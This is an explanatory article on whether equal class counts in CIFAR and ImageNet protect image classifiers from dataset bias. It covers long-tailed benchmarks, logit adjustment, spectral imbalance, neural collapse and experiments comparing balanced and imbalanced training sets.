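# Do balanced benchmarks such as CIFAR and ImageNet protect image models from dataset bias?

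## What class balance, long tails and dataset bias mean

CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare models that recognise objects. Each has the same, or nearly the same, number of pictures of every kind of object. Collections that nobody has balanced in this way have a long tail, which means that a few kinds of object make up most of the pictures and most kinds appear rarely. Models trained on long-tailed collections tend to do poorly on the rare kinds. Balanced classes do not by themselves protect a model trained or tested on CIFAR or ImageNet from dataset bias, which is any systematic difference between a dataset and the images that the model will have to handle.

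Equal class counts remove the advantage that a common class gets from having more images than a rare one, but other sources of bias remain. Cats are still harder to recognise than trucks, and equal counts do not control where the photographs came from or which varieties of an object they show.

### Classes, accuracy and imbalance

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Each label, such as "cat" or "truck", is called a class. Developers fit the model to a training set of pictures with their correct labels, then measure it on a test set of pictures that they didn't use for fitting. A validation set has the same form as a test set, but developers use it for checks during development. ImageNet's organisers keep the test labels secret, so most published ImageNet scores are scores on the validation set.

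Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly. Per-class accuracy, or recall, is the same share within one class. For example, a model that recognises 890 of CIFAR-10's 1,000 test cats has a per-class accuracy of 89% on cats. The class gap is the difference in accuracy between classes. It can be wide even when overall accuracy is good. On ImageNet, one model's per-class accuracy ranged from 100% on its best class to 16% on its worst.

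The class prior and the imbalance factor describe the dataset, not the model. The prior of a class is its share of the training images, n_k / n, where n_k is the number of images in class k and n is the total. Every class in CIFAR-10 has a prior of 10%. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) defines the imbalance factor as the number of training images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. The factor is 1 or close to 1 in a class-balanced dataset and may run into the hundreds in a long-tailed one. The classes with the most images in a long-tailed dataset are called head classes, and those with the fewest are called tail classes.

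### The datasets and how their makers built them

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made the two CIFAR datasets by labelling part of a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Each dataset contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 500 and 100 in each of its hundred. In CIFAR-10, the "automobile" class includes sedans and SUVs, the "truck" class includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. The training set therefore has equal numbers of automobiles and trucks but no pickups.

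ImageNet is much larger, with about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English concepts in a hierarchy. Most published results use ImageNet-1K, a selection of 1,000 categories for an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had crowd workers check the labels. For the first contest, they drew categories at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. A year later, they changed 321 categories because the contest now included locating objects, dropping those that were hard to locate within a picture, such as "New Zealand beach".

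ImageNet-1K's training set is only nearly balanced. The organisers' data page, ImageNet (2017), lists 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, so the imbalance factor is 1.78. The mean is about 1,281, so most classes must be close to the maximum. The full ImageNet had about 650 images per category on average, roughly half as many, which suggests that the near-balance is partly due to the organisers choosing categories with many images. The validation set is exactly balanced, with 50 images per class, so each image accounts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy.

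The best-known long-tailed benchmarks are versions of CIFAR and ImageNet with training images removed. To make CIFAR-LT, Cui and colleagues keep n × μ^i images of class i, where n is the original count, i is the class's label number starting from 0, and μ is a constant between 0 and 1. They leave the test set whole. For CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100, class 9 keeps one image in a hundred, so μ^9 = 0.01 and μ is about 0.6. Airplane, with label 0, keeps all 5,000 images, automobile about 3,000 and bird about 1,800, and so on down to truck with 50. A class's place in this tail depends on its label number, not on how rare the object is in the world. The procedure also shrinks the training set from 50,000 images to about 12,400, so models trained on the cut and full versions differ in how much data they saw as well as in its class distribution. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware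 Margin Loss* (2019) adds step imbalance, in which some classes keep all their images and the others all drop to one lower count.

*Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet-1K sampled according to a Pareto distribution, a standard model of long-tailed quantities. The subset keeps about 9% of the images, with between 5 and 1,280 per class, and the test set is again balanced. The paper reports overall accuracy and separate results for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (under 20), which shows how accuracy changes from the head to the tail.

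iNaturalist 2018 has a tail that nobody cut. Its photographs of plants and animals come from a website where volunteers post sightings, and, according to FGVC5 (2018), the workshop that ran the contest, several users had verified them. Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, had already complained that almost uniform benchmarks were a poor match for a long-tailed world. Yet a natural tail is no perfect sample of nature either. Some species are more abundant than others and some are merely easier to photograph, as Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) note in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, and the image counts mix the two. The 2018 version has three validation images per class, according to *Feature Space Augmentation for Long-Tailed Data* (2020). The measured accuracy on any one species can therefore take only four values: 0%, 33%,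 67% or 100%.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Training images per class | Imbalance factor | Test or validation images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1 | 100 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | 1.78 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, cut to factor 100 | 10 | about 12,400 | 50 to 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
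| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 5 to 1,280 | 256 | 50 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 54 on average | 500 | 3 |

### The argument that balance protects a model

The argument that balanced classes protect a model from bias starts with how training weights images. Standard training lowers a model's average error over all training images, weighting each image equally. A class with 5,000 images therefore counts a hundred times as much as a class with 50. Pukowski and Osmani (2025) explain in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* that the large head classes can then dominate training at the expense of the small tail classes.

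Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, make one part of this effect exact. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest, and training changes the weights behind each score. They consider an idealised starting point at which the model gives every class the same probability and every image has the same features. The first change to the weights of class c is then proportional to

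(number of classes × images in class c) − total number of images.

In the full CIFAR-10, where every class has 5,000 images, this term is 10 × 5,000 − 50,000 = 0. In the version where the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, it is about +37,600 for airplanes and −11,900 for trucks. Training therefore raises the score for "airplane" and lowers the score for "truck" before the model has learned what either looks like. Zhu and colleagues point out that the formula covers only the start of training, but the pattern they measured at the end fits it. A standard network trained on ImageNet-LT kept high recall on head classes, while its recall on tail classes was nearly half as high on test images as on training images.

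Class priors also affect a trained model's predictions. When an image is ambiguous, a model that leans towards the more common class makes fewer errors on data like its training data. With equal priors, class frequency gives the model no reason to favour one class over another.

Balance also helps with testing. If a test set contains 990 dogs and 10 otters, a model that always answers "dog" scores 99%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it scores 50%, because overall accuracy on a balanced test set is the mean of the per-class accuracies. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, say that evaluation should treat each class equally, which is why even long-tailed benchmarks usually have balanced test sets.

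The conclusion that CIFAR and ImageNet protect models from dataset bias combines three claims, and the steps above support some of them better than others.

The training claim is that training on equal class counts makes a model perform equally well on every class. This holds only if unequal counts are the only cause, or at least the main cause, of performance gaps between classes, so evidence that imbalance produces a gap does not show that balance closes it.

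The representativeness claim is that equal class counts free a dataset from dataset bias. No step in the argument directly supports this, because none concerns what the pictures show or who took them.

The measurement claim is that a class-balanced test set is a sound way to measure fairness. The dog and otter example does show that balance stops a common class from dominating a rare one in the overall score. Whether that measures fairness depends on whether fairness here means equal treatment of the listed classes.

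Few researchers defend the whole argument in print, and it appears mostly as an assumption that critics attribute to their field. Pukowski and Osmani describe a prevailing view that "data-balanced datasets are optimal" and write that researchers have studied class bias almost entirely as a matter of unequal counts. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) gives a similar account of the literature. Felske and Stiene (2025), in *Optimizing Class Distributions for Bias-Aware Multi-Class Learning*, write that academics often do not question the assumption of an even distribution, since most of the datasets they use already have one. These descriptions come from critics whose papers offer a remedy for the problem they describe, so they are weaker evidence than a statement by someone who holds the view.

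Some papers come close to this claim. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) calls CIFAR-10 "class-unbiased", though in context this clearly refers to class counts. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024), a study of privacy and fairness, goes further and treats CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as "unbiased data". However, the researchers create the bias they study by turning most images of some classes grey, so "unbiased" may mean only "without the grey images". *UnbiasedNets* (2023) gives the clearest support for anything like the training claim, but it defines balance as equal density rather than the equal counts that CIFAR has. Equal density means that every class has the same average number of examples per unit of the space its possible inputs occupy, so a class with more varied members would need more images. The paper suggests that a network trained on data balanced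 in this way could identify all classes equally well.

### Three meanings of bias

The argument is appealing partly because "bias" has several meanings. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) analysed the abstracts of 6,520 articles with software that groups texts by their vocabulary, and found no common definition. Some researchers treat bias as a technical problem of how well an algorithm performs, others as a social and ethical problem, and a few as a statistical setting that can be tuned and is not necessarily bad. For balanced image benchmarks, it is enough to distinguish three meanings.

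One sense of bias is unequal accuracy between classes. *Curvature Balanced Feature Manifold Learning for Long Tailed Classification* (Ma, 2023) measures it as the variance of the per-class accuracies. Two classes at 90% each have a variance of 0, while two at 100% and 80% have the same mean but a variance of 100. The training claim is about bias in this sense.

Bias can also mean that a dataset is an unrepresentative sample of the world, which the representativeness claim denies. *FairFace* (2019) cites a finding that 45% of ImageNet's images came from the United States. Adjusting the class counts would not change that figure unless the new images came from elsewhere. Tang et al. (2022) point out that a dataset with equal classes can still have a long tail of attributes within each class. *A Decade’s Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that neural networks can identify which dataset a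 picture came from, even when the datasets are large, diverse and lightly curated. The networks could not do this if all the datasets were faithful samples of the same world.

The third meaning is unequal treatment of groups of people, such as those defined by gender, skin tone or region. *FairFace* tests for it by checking whether a model's accuracy is independent of race and gender. The classes of an object benchmark mostly don't correspond to such groups. CIFAR-10 has no class of people. CIFAR-100 has five (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), but its labels don't record skin tone or region, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, lists no sensitive features for iNaturalist. Even so, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute includes both CIFAR and ImageNet in a list of 28 vision datasets that appear in fairness research from 2014 to May 2021. Balancing pictures of people by gender or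 skin tone is a separate task from balancing classes, and someone must annotate those traits first. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) proposes to do this for ImageNet's pictures of people and discusses the ethical difficulty of labelling individuals in this way.

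## What theory says equal class counts can and cannot remove

Theory can test the training claim because we can change the number of images in a class in a formula while keeping everything else fixed. With equal counts, accuracy can still differ between classes because some have more varied images than others, and these gaps can be large even with unlimited data.

### How class frequency enters a model's scores

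Standard training teaches a classifier to estimate the probability of each class given an image. Bayes' rule, the basic formula for updating probabilities on evidence, splits this probability into parts. In logarithms:

log P(class | image) = log P(image | class) + log P(class) − log P(image)

The first term on the right measures how probable such an image is among pictures of the class, for example trucks. The second is the logarithm of the class prior. The third is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class scores highest.

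In the version of CIFAR-10 with 100 times as many airplanes as trucks, the log-prior term raises the score for "airplane" relative to "truck" by ln 100, or about 4.6, on every image. An image has to fit "truck" more than 100 times as well as "airplane" for "truck" to be the better guess. This keeps total errors low on data like the training data, but it is a problem if trucks matter as much as airplanes.

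In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) therefore aim to minimize balanced error, the mean of the per-class error rates. The best rule for this goal picks the class that the image fits best and ignores the class prior. Their method, logit adjustment, removes the log prior from the class scores, or logits, in one of two ways. The first leaves training unchanged and subtracts the log prior from each score afterwards. The second adds the log prior to the scores during training only, so the network does not have to learn it and its own scores exclude it.

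Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derive the same training loss from Bayes' rule and call it balanced softmax. An ordinary softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total over all classes. Balanced softmax first multiplies each of these terms by the number of training images in the class:

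P(class j) = n_j × e^(s_j) / Σ n_i × e^(s_i)

Here n_j is the image count of class j and s_j is its score. If every class has the same count, n cancels and leaves the ordinary softmax. Logit adjustment also has no effect, since it shifts every score by the same amount. As Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, such losses then reduce to cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Neither method changes anything on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where class counts are equal, so any class gap in a model trained on these datasets must have a cause other than unequal counts.

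### What the correction leaves behind

The derivation assumes that a network's scores reflect the true probabilities, which in principle takes unlimited data. Menon and colleagues first tested their loss where this nearly holds, on 10,000 points drawn from two bell-shaped clouds in the plane, with 5% of the points in the rare class. The adjusted loss came close to the lowest balanced error any rule could reach. It helped less on images, reducing the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.3% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and from 53.1% to 48.9% on ImageNet-LT.

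In theory, the correction should subtract exactly one times the log prior, but other multiples can work better in practice. When Menon and colleagues subtracted one times the log prior after training on long-tailed CIFAR-10, the balanced error was 22.6%, compared with 19.1% for the best multiple. They attribute such differences to inaccurate probability estimates from the networks. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu and colleagues found that a multiple other than one gave the highest average recall on most of the long-tailed datasets they tried.

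Another assumption is that a class's training images resemble its test images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that this is hard to satisfy in the tail, where a few images cannot show all the variety of a class. Logit adjustment subtracts a number from a class's score, which does not supply the missing variety. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that a method combining logit adjustment with extra image augmentation reached 62.4% accuracy on classes with many images and 26.1% on those with few, using CIFAR-100 cut to an imbalance factor of 100.

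A stronger correction does not solve this. When the same experiment also drew images equally often from every class, accuracy on the rare classes rose to 31.4%, but accuracy on the common ones fell to 48.7% and overall accuracy dropped from 47.2% to 45.0%. Ren and colleagues explain that, near the end of training, the two corrections together weight a class by roughly 1/n² instead of 1/n, which overcorrects.

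Equal counts therefore do more than logit adjustment, because they remove the log-prior term and also stop some classes from having far fewer examples than others. However, the same number of images may be enough for one class and too few for another. Ren and colleagues derive an upper bound on the balanced error in which each class contributes a term that shrinks with the square root of its image count. These terms are equal when the counts and margins are equal, but only because the bound uses one measure of complexity for every class. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues derive a bound that lets the variety of images differ between classes.

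### A worked example with two classes

A small example shows the difference between an effect of counts and an effect of variety. Suppose a single number, x, describes each image. In class A, x follows a bell curve centred on +1, and in class B it follows one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate rule is to answer A when x is above 0 and B when it is below. This rule misclassifies 15.9% of the images in each class.

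Now let A be 100 times as common as B. For these two curves, the log of the likelihood ratio of A to B at x is 2x. The most accurate rule answers A when 2x + ln 100 is above 0, or when x is above −2.30. It misclassifies 90.4% of class B but only 0.05% of class A. Its overall error is 0.94%, hardly better than the 0.99% that comes from always answering A. Subtracting ln 100 moves the threshold back to 0 and returns the error rate for both classes to 15.9%.

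In the last case, the classes are equally common again, but B has a standard deviation of 2. If the rule still goes by the sign of x, it misclassifies 15.9% of A and 30.9% of B.

A threshold at 0 is no longer the most accurate rule, but switching to the most accurate one widens the gap between the two classes' error rates. That rule assigns x to class A when x lies between −0.24 and 3.57, because values outside that range are more likely to come from class B's wider curve. This lowers the average error from 23.4% to 22.7%, but the error rate is now 11.3% for class A and 34.0% for class B. A threshold at 0.33 would make the error rates equal, at 25.2% each, so equalizing them here reduces overall accuracy. More data would not help, because all these rules already use the exact curves.

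| Class sizes | Standard deviation of A and B | Rule | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 and 1 | A above 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A 100 times as common | 1 and 1 | A above −2.30 | 0.05% | 90.4% |
| A 100 times as common, log prior subtracted | 1 and 1 | A above 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Equal | 1 and 2 | A above 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Equal | 1 and 2 | A between −0.24 and 3.57 | 11.3% | 34.0% |
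| Equal | 1 and 2 | A above 0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% |

We can use the same example to estimate how much ImageNet-1K's slight imbalance could matter. An imbalance factor of 1.78 means the log-priors of the largest and smallest classes differ by about 0.57. With both standard deviations at 1, that difference would move the threshold to −0.29 and produce errors of 9.9% and 23.8%. Few pairs of ImageNet classes differ this much in size, though, and the effect is small for classes that overlap less than these two.

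### Classes whose images vary by different amounts

Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, extend this kind of example to many dimensions. Each image becomes a list of numbers, called features. The two classes have means θ* and −θ*, and each class y has its own covariance matrix Σ_y, which records how much its images vary in every direction. The classifier multiplies the features by a list of weights θ̂, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Its error on class y is

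Q( (θ̂ · θ*) / √(θ̂ᵀ Σ_y θ̂) )

where Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The numerator measures how well the weights line up with the difference between the class means, and it is the same for both classes. The denominator is the standard deviation of class y along the direction that the classifier uses. In the example above, Q(1/1) gives 15.9% and Q(1/2) gives 30.9%. Class counts do not appear in the formula, although they influence which weights training arrives at.

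The paper's main theorem accounts for that influence. It gives the exact error on each class for weights learned from data, in the limit where the number of images and the number of features both grow in a fixed ratio. Kaushik and colleagues use it to study what happens when classes have different eigenvalues, which are the variances of a class along its main directions. They call this difference spectral imbalance, because the eigenvalues of a class together form its spectrum.

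In one calculation, the class counts stayed equal while all the eigenvalues of one class were multiplied by a growing factor. The error on that class rose steeply, and the error on the other class rose less, so the gap widened. Extra variation in one class can raise the error on the other because both share one set of weights. Simulations with 1,000 training images and 500 features agreed closely with the theorem.

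A small gap between the two classes' errors did not always mean a good classifier. In another calculation, where every eigenvalue was either large or small, Kaushik and colleagues varied the proportion of large eigenvalues in the first class and kept it at half in the second. Both classes had their lowest error when the first class had no large eigenvalues, but the gap was smallest when the two proportions matched.

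They also varied the counts and the spectra together. When one class had larger eigenvalues throughout, changing the class proportions had little effect on the gap. In two other settings, an unequal split could widen or narrow the gap, depending on which class received more images. Even in this simple model, therefore, equal counts do not always treat two classes most equally.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Kaushik and colleagues examined 11 pretrained ImageNet encoders, the parts of networks that turn images into features for a linear classifier to read. On average, accuracy was 97% on an encoder's hundred best classes and 44% on its hundred worst. For each class, they fitted a curve to the eigenvalues, ordered from largest to smallest, and compared the curve's height with the class's accuracy. The correlation averaged −0.68 and ranged from −0.56 to −0.77 across encoders,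 so classes with more variable features tended to do worse. A correlation of −0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy between classes. How fast the eigenvalues fell off had almost no correlation with accuracy.

These results are good evidence that unequal spread accompanies unequal accuracy when class counts are nearly equal, but weaker evidence that spread is the cause. An encoder may scatter a class's images because it has failed to learn what they have in common, so a wide spectrum may be partly a result of that failure. The class ranking also changes with the encoder. On average, 31% of classes moved by more than 100 places out of 1,000 between two encoders, so a class's difficulty is not a fixed property of its photographs. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear classifiers and does not explain how training produces unequal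 spectra. They describe spectral imbalance as one factor, possibly among others.

### Neural collapse and minority collapse

One line of theory seems to support the training claim more strongly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already labels every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks on seven datasets, which included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet cut to exactly 600 images per class. As training went on, the networks moved towards a very regular arrangement, which Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse. It has four parts:

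- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and spread out so that every pair forms the same angle. With ten classes, this angle is about 96 degrees.
- The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

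In the fully collapsed state, every class occupies a region of the same shape and every pair of classes is equally far apart. If test images behaved the same way, cats would be no harder to recognise than trucks.

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a simplified model, every best solution has this symmetry when class counts are equal. The model drops the network's earlier layers and treats the last layer's features as numbers that training can set freely. With unequal counts, the model predicts minority collapse, in which the weights of the rare classes draw together. Once the imbalance is severe enough, these weights become identical and the classifier cannot distinguish the rare classes. Fang and colleagues derived this effect from the model before confirming it in experiments with trained networks.

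Subtracting log priors after training cannot undo minority collapse, a harm caused by class imbalance. If two rare classes have the same weights and the same number of images, the subtraction changes both scores by the same amount, so they remain tied. Equal class counts prevent minority collapse, which is an argument for balance.

The symmetry result is much weaker support for the training claim, because the simplified model contains no images. Its features are chosen freely to minimize the loss, so classes can differ only in their counts. A cat class and a truck class of the same size are interchangeable by assumption. The proof therefore shows that equal counts introduce no asymmetry of their own, but not that real cats and trucks are equally easy to learn.

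Neural collapse also mainly describes training images, and a network that makes no errors on those images has no accuracy gap between classes there anyway. Papyan and colleagues' three ImageNet networks labelled at least 99.6% of their training images correctly, but their final test accuracies were 64%, 62% and 50%. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the features of training images collapsed but those of test images did not. In several of its experiments, stronger collapse on training images went with worse performance on test images.

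On ImageNet, even the training features do not collapse fully. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues compare the typical spread of a class's features with the length of its mean. The ratio is about 0.00075 on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, and about 0.33 on ImageNet, more than 400 times as large. They give two reasons, the first being that ImageNet is a harder task. Papyan and colleagues' plots show the same trend. On MNIST, variation within classes is about a ten-thousandth of the variation between classes, while on ImageNet it is larger than the variation between classes. The second reason is that developers usually stop training well before collapse could finish, and they crop, flip or otherwise alter the training images, which adds variety within each class. Papyan and colleagues trained for hundreds of passes through the data and did not alter the images like this.

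Some of the predicted symmetry appears on ImageNet. The weights for different classes have nearly equal lengths, as expected when no class has more examples than another. However, the angles between them are unequal, and easy classes are further apart from the rest. The remaining spread is also larger in hard classes than in easy ones, and in Kaushik and colleagues' formula, greater spread along the classifier's direction means a higher error regardless of the class counts.

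## Experiments that change only the number of images per class

Researchers can test the training claim by changing the number of training images per class while keeping the classes and test images the same. These experiments are the best support for the claim. Unequal counts cause large gaps in accuracy between classes, and dividing the same total evenly among the classes raises average accuracy. However, some classes still have lower accuracy than others when every class has the same number of images.

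### Bird photographs with equal and unequal counts

In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2017, Van Horn and Perona built a series of training sets covering the same 1,000 bird species. The photographs came from eBird, a project in which birdwatchers record sightings and regional experts check them. The test set stayed fixed at 30 images per species, and no photographer's pictures of a species appeared in both training and testing. Each run took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the bird photographs.

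The experiment began with ten images of each species. Ten species, the head, were then given more images, while the other 990, the tail, stayed at ten each. As the head grew from 10 to 10,000 images per species, accuracy on it rose from 24.7% to 94.7%, but accuracy on the tail rose only from 33.2% to 34.8%. Overall accuracy reached only 35.4%, because 99% of the test images show tail species.

Their results also allow a comparison between two training sets of nearly equal size. The imbalanced set has 10,000 images for each of ten head species and ten for each of the other 990, which makes 109,900 in total. The balanced set has 100 images of every species, or 100,000 in total. Overall accuracy was 71.5% with the balanced set, about twice as high as with the imbalanced one. However, accuracy on the ten head species was lower with the balanced set, at 55.7% compared with 94.7%.

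An even split raises average accuracy because each extra image of a class helps less than the one before. In the balanced bird datasets, ten times as many images cut the error rate at least in half, so an additional photograph helps much more for a species with ten pictures than for one with 10,000. Van Horn and Perona used this pattern to estimate how much a more realistic long tail increases the error. Their largest long-tailed dataset, modelled on the distribution in eBird, had 550,692 images of 2,215 species and gave an average error of 48.6%. They estimate that spreading the same number of images evenly, at about 249 per species, would reduce the error to about 27%. They took this figure from the curve for balanced datasets rather than training a network on such a set.

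The balanced runs are also evidence against the training claim. With 100 images of every species, the network scored 55.7% on the ten species that later formed the head and 71.6% on the other 990. The ten species had 300 test images in total, so chance in which images were chosen would typically shift their score by only about three percentage points. Every species had the same number of images, so image counts cannot explain the 16-point gap. Only species with more than 10,000 photographs could be in the head, so some of the most photographed birds were harder than average for the network.

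### Scarcity and competition

A rare class can suffer from scarcity, when it has too few training images for the network to learn what it looks like, or from competition, when the network gives its images the labels of more common classes. Van Horn and Perona scored the tail images in two ways that help separate these harms. One score allowed all 1,000 species as answers, and the other excluded the head species. The table shows their results for a head of 100 species and a tail of 900.

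| Images per head species | Images per tail species | Head accuracy | Tail accuracy, all species allowed | Tail accuracy, head species ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 25.8% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 86.1% | 38.6% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 65.2% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 84.9% | 71.5% | 75.3% |

With 1,000 images per head species and ten per tail species, excluding the head species from the possible answers raised tail accuracy from 38.6% to 50.9%. Little of this 12.3-point gain came from having fewer answers to choose from, since excluding the same 100 species in the balanced datasets added only one point.

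Scarcity did more harm. With the head species still ignored, increasing the tail from ten to 100 images per species raised its accuracy by 24.4 points, from 50.9% to 75.3%. If the tail images are added first, they raise accuracy by 32.9 points and ignoring the head then adds 3.8, so scarcity accounts for most of the harm in either order.

When the head species grew from ten to 1,000 images each, tail accuracy with the head ignored rose from 35.0% to 50.9%, although the tail still had the same ten images per species. The network had learned features from the extra head images that also help with other birds, but competition from the head species hid most of the benefit. These results qualify Van Horn and Perona's conclusion that the transfer of learning from common to rare species is negligible.

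A comparison on four long-tailed datasets modelled on eBird also supports this reading. One network was trained on all the species and another on the tail species alone. When both had to choose only among tail species, the network trained on all the species scored 0.4 to 7.5 points higher.

Showing the network every species equally often does not make up for having fewer images of some species, because ten photographs repeated a hundred times have less variety than a thousand different photographs. Van Horn and Perona tested equal sampling on two datasets with 1,000 images per head species and ten per tail species. Average tail accuracy was 32.1% and 33.5% with equal sampling, compared with 34.2% and 38.6% with ordinary sampling.

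### ImageNet and CIFAR with and without a tail

ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-LT have the same 1,000 classes and the same test images, so they seem to offer a similar comparison. A standard 50-layer network trained on all of ImageNet-1K labels about 76% of the test images correctly. Zhu and colleagues trained the same type of network on ImageNet-LT in the standard way, and it scored 44.9%. Its accuracy was 66.0% on many-shot classes, 38.1% on medium-shot classes and 8.8% on few-shot classes.

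The difference of about 31 points overstates the effect of imbalance, because ImageNet-LT has less than a tenth as many training images. For a fair test, Zhang and colleagues sampled a balanced dataset of the same size from the original ImageNet, with about 116 images per class. After 200 passes through the data, a network scored 57.8% when trained on the balanced subset and 46.8% when trained on ImageNet-LT. After 90 passes, the scores were 57.3% and 45.5%.

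With training sets of equal size, then, imbalance reduced performance by 11 or 12 points, a little over a third of the apparent difference. Most of the rest comes from the smaller training set. This split is approximate because Zhang and colleagues used a slightly different type of network.

These are overall figures, but the training claim is about differences between classes. If the few-shot classes in ImageNet-LT happened to be the hardest, networks would do badly on them even with equal image counts. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence against this by comparing how much probability two networks gave to the correct class on ImageNet-LT's training images. A network trained on ImageNet-LT gave more to classes with more images, while one trained on the full ImageNet-1K gave similar amounts across classes. The second network had already learned from these images, which would hide some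 differences in difficulty, but the result still suggests that the 57-point gap between many-shot and few-shot classes is mainly due to their image counts.

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) made a second equal-size comparison, between ImageNet-LT and a balanced subset of about 115,000 images. It pretrained networks on each, both with labels and by contrastive learning, in which a network sees no labels and learns to give similar features to differently altered copies of the same photograph. The features learned without labels were less sensitive to changes in the dataset's make-up. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) found the same for class imbalance across a range of dataset sizes.

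Their explanation is that training on labels does not reward a network for learning features of common classes that are not needed to predict the labels, even if those features would help with rare classes. Some of the harm from imbalance therefore depends on the training method as well as the images.

The CIFAR datasets show a similar pattern, although here too the long-tailed versions are much smaller than the full ones. A 32-layer network scores about 93% on CIFAR-10 when trained on the full training set and about 70% when trained on the long-tailed version with an imbalance factor of 100. On CIFAR-100, the figures are about 71% and 38%.

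In CIFAR-10-LT, classes with higher label numbers have fewer training images, so the medium group that Zhu and colleagues use always contains cats, deer and dogs, and the tail group always contains frogs, horses, ships and trucks. With an imbalance factor of 10, every medium class has at least 1,391 training images and no tail class has more than 1,077. A network trained with balanced softmax, which corrects for class priors, still scored higher on the tail group (89.0%) than on the medium group (84.2%), so the content of the classes can matter more than the number of images when the imbalance is mild. At a factor of 100, the order reversed, with 75.8% on the medium group and 71.4% on the tail.

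### What rebalancing the classifier recovers

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, asked whether imbalance damages a network's encoder, also called its backbone, or the linear classifier that reads its features. Their answer, decoupled training, has two stages:

- Train the whole network on the long-tailed data.
- Keep the backbone fixed and train a new classifier on its features, drawing images equally often from every class.

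They also varied how the first stage draws images. The probability of drawing an image from class j was

p_j = n_j^q / Σ n_i^q

where n_j is the number of training images in class j and q lies between 0 and 1. With q = 1, every image is equally likely, so in ImageNet-LT the largest class comes up 256 times as often as the smallest. With q = ½, it comes up 16 times as often, and with q = 0, every class comes up equally often.

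Kang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling (q = 1) produced the best features. In a later test on ImageNet-LT by Zhang and colleagues, decoupled training reached 50.3% when the first stage used ordinary sampling. It reached only 43.0% when that stage drew every class equally often, below the 46.8% from standard uncorrected training. Equal sampling probably does worse because it repeats the few tail images and uses fewer of the many different head images, so the backbone trains on less variety.

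Another of their corrections needs no further training. After standard training, common classes tend to have larger classifier weights, which favours them when the network compares scores. Kang and colleagues divide the list of weights for each class, w_j, by a power of its length:

new w_j = w_j / ‖w_j‖^τ

Setting τ to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives every class a weight vector of the same length. The chosen value is in between. Like logit adjustment, this rescaling weakens the advantage of common classes without changing the features.

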